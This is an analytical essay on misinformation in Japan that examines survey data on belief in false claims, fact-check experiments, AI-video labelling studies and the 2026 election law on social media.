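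The information integrity surveys by Dentsu Soken and JFC also focus on habits and attitudes. In the February 2025 survey, which Yamaguchi supervised, 47% had never fact-checked anything, and 64.3% had never learned how to. False information made 48.3% feel stressed or anxious, and 44.4% said it had reduced their interest in news. A year later, 31.9% of 5,000 respondents said they did not particularly want anyone to verify information for them. Only 8.6% understood the term "echo chamber", a setting where like-minded people keep reinforcing one another's views. That is a poor result for public education, although people can doubt a rumour without knowing the term.

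A separate survey by Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University produced a much worse result. According to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026), Ogasawara questioned 1,793 voters between the night of the general election on 8 February and 10 February. About half, 921 people, had come across at least one of five false claims from the campaign, and about 80% of those who came across a claim believed it. The most widely known claim was that foreigners buying for investment had caused the rise in condominium prices, and 89.6% of those who had heard it believed it.

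Undecided respondents may partly explain why Ogasawara found 80% when the ministry found 48.4% three months later. If we count only people who took a side in the earlier surveys, belief rises to 78% in 2024, 64% in 2025 and 70% in 2026. A questionnaire that pushed people to choose would therefore get close to Ogasawara's figure even if people were no more gullible. Timing probably matters as well, because Ogasawara's voters answered within two days of the campaign, before many corrections could have reached them. The claim about condominiums is also easier to believe than the one about an arrest warrant for Bill Gates, because it offers a simple cause for a price rise that people had seen for themselves.

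Ogasawara found that television was the most common place where people said they had encountered the claims, at 32.7%, ahead of news sites and apps at 22.7% and social media at 20.0%. Belief was also highest among those who named television, at 84.9%. People may misremember where they heard something, and some may have seen a programme debunking a claim and remembered only the claim. Ogasawara raised the possibility that television news had helped to spread the falsehoods and called for care in reporting fact-checks.

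### Recognising a false claim and recognising an AI fake

People cite these figures in arguments about deepfakes, but the surveys mostly tested how respondents judged written claims. The 2024 study and the ministry's 2026 survey list their test items as short written statements, and neither identifies any item as AI-made. Two of the ministry's seven items describe scenes that someone could have faked on video: an argument outside a women's toilet in a foreign shopping centre, and an Iranian attack on a CIA headquarters in Dubai. Even if fake footage helped to spread these claims, respondents only had to judge a sentence, not a picture.

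Readers check a false sentence about welfare in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. The finding that people believe about half of the false claims they meet is therefore a reasonable guide to what would happen if AI wrote more of them, provided they were about as plausible. With a photograph or a recording, the only question is often whether it is genuine, and judging that is a separate skill from knowing the subject. Someone who knows a great deal about welfare rules might have no idea whether a voice is synthetic.

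Dentsu Soken asked in its 2026 survey who should deal with malicious AI-made falsehoods, but not whether respondents could recognise them. Apart from the creator, 35.1% held the users who spread them responsible, 27.2% the platforms and 25.5% the companies that provide generative AI. 68.6% agreed that users should develop the ability to tell what is correct, but nobody measured whether they can, at least for images.

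Ziegler (2026), in *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen*, reported on a Yomiuri poll in which 91% of respondents feared manipulation through AI-made falsehoods. In the ministry's survey, however, nearly half of respondents (before weighting) leaned towards disagreeing that a deepfake would deceive them. The two findings are compatible if people worry mainly about other people being deceived.

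In 2023, Yamaguchi forecast that people would be unable to tell real content from fake by eye by November 2025 at the latest. Yamaguchi, Yamasaki and Morishita (2026) discussed the February 2025 survey in *How to Deal with Fake Information*, a conversation published in January 2026, and Yamaguchi said that this would happen "soon". So by Yamaguchi's own account, it had not happened by the forecast date. The forecast may not be off by much, and it may already hold for some kinds of content, such as a short, blurry clip on a phone.

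Yamaguchi mentioned a fake video of bears that had recently attracted attention, but one successful fake doesn't show how many people recognise false content. A proper test would show people a random mix of real and AI-made pictures and count both the fakes they miss and the real pictures they wrongly flag. Suppose a participant correctly flags 80 of 100 fakes but also flags 70 of 100 real photographs. A recognition rate based only on the fakes would be 80%, because people can score well on that measure by flagging most pictures as fake. Across all 200 pictures, the participant is right about only 110, or 55%, which is barely better than guessing.

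## What does Yamaguchi propose, and would it work?

In the May 2023 paper for the AI Strategy Council, Yamaguchi argued against banning generative AI because a ban would obstruct useful work, while abuse would continue where it is harder to see. Yamaguchi mostly proposes softer remedies: fact-checks, teaching, technical tools and pressure on platforms.

### Few new laws, strict use of old ones

Yamaguchi wants to add only the new rules needed to limit the harm and to apply existing law as strictly as possible. For instance, a deepfake made to cheat a company is already fraud, and Yamaguchi expects firm enforcement to deter pranksters as well. Because the technology changes quickly, Yamaguchi also asked for a standing body that can meet as soon as a new risk appears.

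Disasters and elections are harder cases. Yamaguchi accepted that the government might treat them specially to prevent chaos, but urged caution. The paper gives the example of an exception in Japan's privacy rules that lets a neighbourhood association pass on personal data without consent after a major disaster, if lives or property are at stake and consent is hard to get. That exception has a clear trigger and a narrow purpose. An election is an equally clear trigger, but someone would still have to decide what is false during the campaign.

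In November 2023, Yamaguchi gave a Communications Ministry panel the main reason for this caution. A law against falsehoods may do good at first, while officials apply it narrowly, but they may later stretch its meaning and use it against critics. Yamaguchi thinks this is especially likely with falsehoods and defamation, because both are hard to define precisely. His examples were Malaysia and Russia, where governments have used such laws against hostile reporting and opposition politicians.

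The examples show that the danger is real, but not how likely it is in Japan, where courts and newspapers are freer to resist. They also involve governments acting against speakers, and officials have much less scope to misuse a law that makes platforms publish figures. Even a careful law can do harm abroad, though. GLOCOM's 2024 review notes criticism that authoritarian governments have used German and EU platform laws as a pretext for harsher laws of their own, but it does not settle whether the European laws caused the others.

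The public is less cautious than Yamaguchi. In a survey from his 2022 book, 74% thought fake news needed legal regulation. That figure doesn't show which regulation they wanted, since people who want fake adverts taken down and people who want liars jailed would both say yes. It also does little to ease the worry about Malaysia and Russia, because a majority can be comfortable with a law that silences a minority. But it does mean a politician who proposes firmer rules can expect support.

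### What the 2026 election law requires

On 23 June 2026, ruling and opposition parties agreed on a bill on social media use, after AI videos had circulated in the February general election (J-CAST, *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか*, 2026). A lower-house committee approved it unanimously two days later (Jiji Press, *Lower House Panel OKs Bills on Social Media Use*, 2026). The Diet, Japan's parliament, enacted it on 13 July. It takes effect on 1 March 2027, in time for local elections expected that April.

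Anyone who posts campaign material online will have to mark images and videos that AI has made or altered. The Communications Ministry's outline of the law exempts trivial edits and anything nobody would mistake for real footage, such as a cartoon. For material meant to stop a candidate from winning, the duty applies only from the official start of the campaign to polling day. The wording covers images and video, so it appears to exclude a cloned voice with no picture.

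Internet users must also not harm the fairness of an election by publishing falsehoods or distorted facts about candidates. Large platforms must take "necessary measures" to reduce the harm from such material, and each year must publish what they have done. The internal affairs minister will write guidelines for them. None of this carries a penalty, and the platforms choose the measures, as Jiji Press noted in *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026).

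Yamaguchi's magazine article on election interference appeared two days after the law passed. Its headline included the phrase "institutional measures", which sounds more interventionist than Yamaguchi's cautious position in 2023. The law fits most of what Yamaguchi asked for that year, since it bans no tools and leaves much to the industry. The provision on users fits less well, because "distorted facts" is the kind of vague phrase Yamaguchi warned about. The provision carries no penalty, so nobody can use it to jail a critic, but a later parliament could add a penalty with a short amendment.

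Supporters of the law prioritize the integrity of elections. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the internal affairs minister, called the rules "extremely important" for fair elections, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026). An earlier Yomiuri poll found that many voters distrusted election information on social media, according to The Japan News in *In Japan, social media facilitates spread of radical, dubious claims* (2025). The newspaper also urged the parties to speed up their talks on regulation.

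The lack of penalties is the obvious weakness for people who want firmer rules. Ichiro Aisawa, an LDP lawmaker who co-sponsored the bills, replied that public opinion and users' freedom to switch platforms would push companies to act. This seems optimistic, since people mostly stay on a platform because their friends are there, and a yearly report could arrive months after a campaign of less than two weeks. Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University, told J-CAST that election boards, police and platforms need a framework for working together, now that social media lets people interfere from outside a constituency.

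The European Union can fine platforms, and the business daily Nikkei suggested that Japan held back to avoid the friction such fines have caused between the EU and the United States. But a government can be firm with platforms without punishing speakers. Eijiro Mizutani (2024), in *偽情報にどう向き合うか*, described how the EU's code of practice asks signatories to cut off income from disinformation and make political advertising transparent, without directly punishing authors.

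Fines could threaten free expression, which Yamaguchi worries about. If a company can be fined for leaving a falsehood up but not for deleting a true post, it will delete too much. A fine for failing to publish data wouldn't create that incentive, so it is probably the safest penalty Japan could add.

### Fact-checks work on people who read them

Yamaguchi is more enthusiastic about fact-checks, and the 2024 study includes an experiment on them. GLOCOM showed participants a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines and divided those who failed to recognise it as false into four groups. Three groups read a fact-check, published by the government, BuzzFeed Japan or a mass-media company, and the fourth read nothing. Everyone then judged the claim again.

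Among those who read the government's article, 49.7% now judged the claim correctly, compared with 53.9% for BuzzFeed's and 58.8% for the mass media's. GLOCOM concluded that about half had changed their minds. However, some people would have changed their answer without reading anything, because being asked again suggests that the first answer was wrong. The effect of a fact-check is the difference between its readers and the group that read nothing. If 10% of that group had switched, for example, the effect of the mass-media article would be about 49 percentage points, not 59.

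Even allowing generously for this, the effect is large. It is less certain that the publisher's name explains the differences between the articles, which may also have differed in clarity or length. The order is still awkward, because public bodies were the most popular choice (35.0%) when GLOCOM asked people whose checks they wanted to see. GLOCOM would welcome government checks on disasters and health but is wary of them in politics, where officials could label an inconvenient claim false.

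The larger problem is that only 8.9% of respondents had ever seen any of the fact-checking sites on GLOCOM's list. JFC, the best known, had reached 6.5%. Even if everyone in that 8.9% read the right article and it worked as well as the mass-media one, it would correct only about one in twenty of the people who had failed to recognise the falsehood.

Fact-checks can also spread in other ways, though. Yamaguchi cites a rumour from March 2021 that Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga's vaccination had been faked. At first 95% of the tweets endorsed the rumour, but after a fact-check appeared, 99.79% spread the correction. These are shares of tweets, not of people, so those who believed the rumour may have just stopped tweeting about it. Still, someone who looked up the rumour that week would mostly have found the correction.

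People who had changed their habits told GLOCOM's interviewers that they came across fact-checks among other search results. GLOCOM therefore wants search engines and social networks to put fact-checks near the top. Google and Meta were already doing something similar abroad, but as of February 2024 neither had a Japanese fact-checking partner for it. GLOCOM deserves credit for pointing out this gap in its report, since Google helped fund the research.

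### Teaching people to doubt themselves

In the November 2024 slides, Yamaguchi responds to the overconfidence finding by asking teachers to tell people that they can be fooled even if they know the material. This reasoning is sound if confidence makes people check less, because a lesson that raised confidence more than skill could then leave pupils worse off.

Yamaguchi proposes concentrating on a few habits, taught as a checklist. These include using image search to find other copies of a picture online and opening the links in a post to see where a claim comes from. In the 2024 regression, people who did either were more likely to recognise falsehoods, but only 6.7% used image search and 9.3% followed links.

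Image search is very good at exposing old photographs with new captions, but much less useful against new AI-generated pictures, which have no earlier copy to find. The habit of using image search has some of the best evidence behind it, but it therefore suits the falsehoods that were common in 2022 and 2023 better than the ones Yamaguchi expects.

People who had learned how to verify information were more likely to have these habits. Among them, 12.6% used image search and 16.5% followed links, compared with 4.6% and 6.7% of those who hadn't learned. But they were also twice as likely to check claims by reading other users' comments (22.5% against 11.1%), a habit associated with worse recognition. Perhaps the lessons encouraged every kind of checking, or perhaps curious people both take lessons and check more. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that the lessons improved anyone's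 judgment.

Yamaguchi also recommends "prebunking", or warning people about false information in advance. Before a disaster, for example, an authority could describe the rumours that usually follow one. The warning can go out with the evacuation advice, which avoids the limited reach of fact-checks. The slides offer little evidence for prebunking beyond the remark that it is attracting attention. It is promising mainly because the warning is specific. Someone who has heard that fake flood pictures circulate after typhoons can be suspicious of flood pictures without doubting the weather forecast.

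The format is also a problem. In GLOCOM's survey, 28.1% wanted to learn from online videos and only 4.1% from workshops where they would check facts themselves. Yamaguchi proposes short videos for most people and longer courses for a minority. That is realistic, although people learn skills like image search by practising them.

### Detection tools and labels

Yamaguchi doesn't expect teaching to be enough, because AI fakes will go beyond what human literacy can handle. The 2023 paper calls for software that detects AI-made content to be freely available to everyone, and for newsrooms and fact-checkers to be especially well equipped. But forgers could use the same software to adjust a fake until it passes. Yamaguchi also mentions Originator Profile, a technology that attaches information about the sender to online content. It avoids false alarms on real pictures because it identifies the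 source of content rather than trying to detect fakes. However, it can't identify the source of a bystander's phone video unless the bystander has signed up.

Yamaguchi thinks platforms should label AI content. Yuya Shibuya's laboratory at the University of Tokyo tested such labels in *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026). The team took true and false headlines from the work of fact-checking organisations, turned them into short videos with commercial AI tools, and showed the videos to social media users in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and Indonesia. The final sample was the 5,443 people who passed attention checks, 1,285 of them in Japan.

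The team randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw a small "AI-generated" label in the corner of the video, like those platforms use now. Another saw a prominent message before and after the video, and the third saw no warning. All participants rated each video's accuracy on a seven-point scale.

The small label had no significant effect on the ratings, though it made people 2.18 percentage points more likely to choose the middle answer. The prominent message lowered the accuracy ratings, but it didn't help people tell true videos from false ones. When the team asked for reasons, only 33 of 7,580 answers mentioned a label or warning, and nine of those came from people who hadn't been shown one. In many of these nine, "message" meant the content of the video.

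Shibuya's team concluded that discreet labels aren't enough to stop people from accepting falsehoods. That is fair, but the study's design made it hard for any label to do better. AI had made all of the videos, including the true ones, so the label was correct on every video and didn't indicate which claims were false. Even viewers who understood it perfectly had no reason to rate the false videos lower than before.

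Election deepfakes are different because if a video shows a candidate taking a bribe, nearly all a voter needs to know is that AI made it. So the experiment doesn't show that the labels in the 2026 law will fail, but it does suggest that many viewers won't notice or use a small one. The official outline requires a correct notice on the viewer's screen but doesn't set its size.

Labels can also be lost when videos are copied. J-CAST describes an AI video from the February campaign in which elderly women praised Prime Minister Takaichi's speech. The original was labelled as AI-made, but by 3 February it had disappeared and a copy without the label was circulating. Under the new law, anyone who posts such a copy as campaign material would also have to label it, but would face no penalty for failing to do so.

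### What Yamaguchi asks of platforms

Yamaguchi's first demand of platforms is transparency specific to Japan. Most of the large platforms are foreign, and a Japanese official can't learn from a worldwide count of deleted posts whether anyone reviews posts in Japanese. If figures for Japan show that one platform's measure works, others can copy it. The yearly reports under the 2026 law could provide some of these figures, depending on how precise the minister's guidelines are. If a company reports only that it "strengthened its response", nobody can compare its measures with those of other platforms. Yamaguchi also wants platforms to be able to deal with users in Japanese.

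Another demand is to stop advertising money from reaching Japanese-language websites that carry falsehoods. The parties took up a similar idea for social media. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Oblige Social Media Operators to Combat Fake Info* (2026), the measures expected of platforms included halting reward payments to users. A resolution adopted alongside the law recommends this for users who break a platform's terms. This remedy is consistent with Yamaguchi's caution about censorship because it takes away users' income from speech without taking away their right to speak.

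It should work best against people who post falsehoods purely for money, like the Macedonian students. It would do little against someone trying to damage a rival candidate, or a manipulation service paid by clients. Mistakes would also hurt honest publishers, so platforms would need to offer appeals.

Yamaguchi's request that platforms share data with researchers has received less attention from politicians, although much of the other evidence depends on it. Shibuya's team collected 3.37 million posts from X in October and November 2025 but couldn't establish how the platform's algorithm affected the spread of falsehoods, or how far bots and organised groups were involved. It blamed this mainly on its limited access to platform data. Anyone testing whether labels or payment cuts reduce sharing on a real platform, rather than in a questionnaire, would face the same obstacle. According to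 its official outline, the 2026 law requires platforms to publish an annual account of their own measures, but not to give researchers the data to check it.
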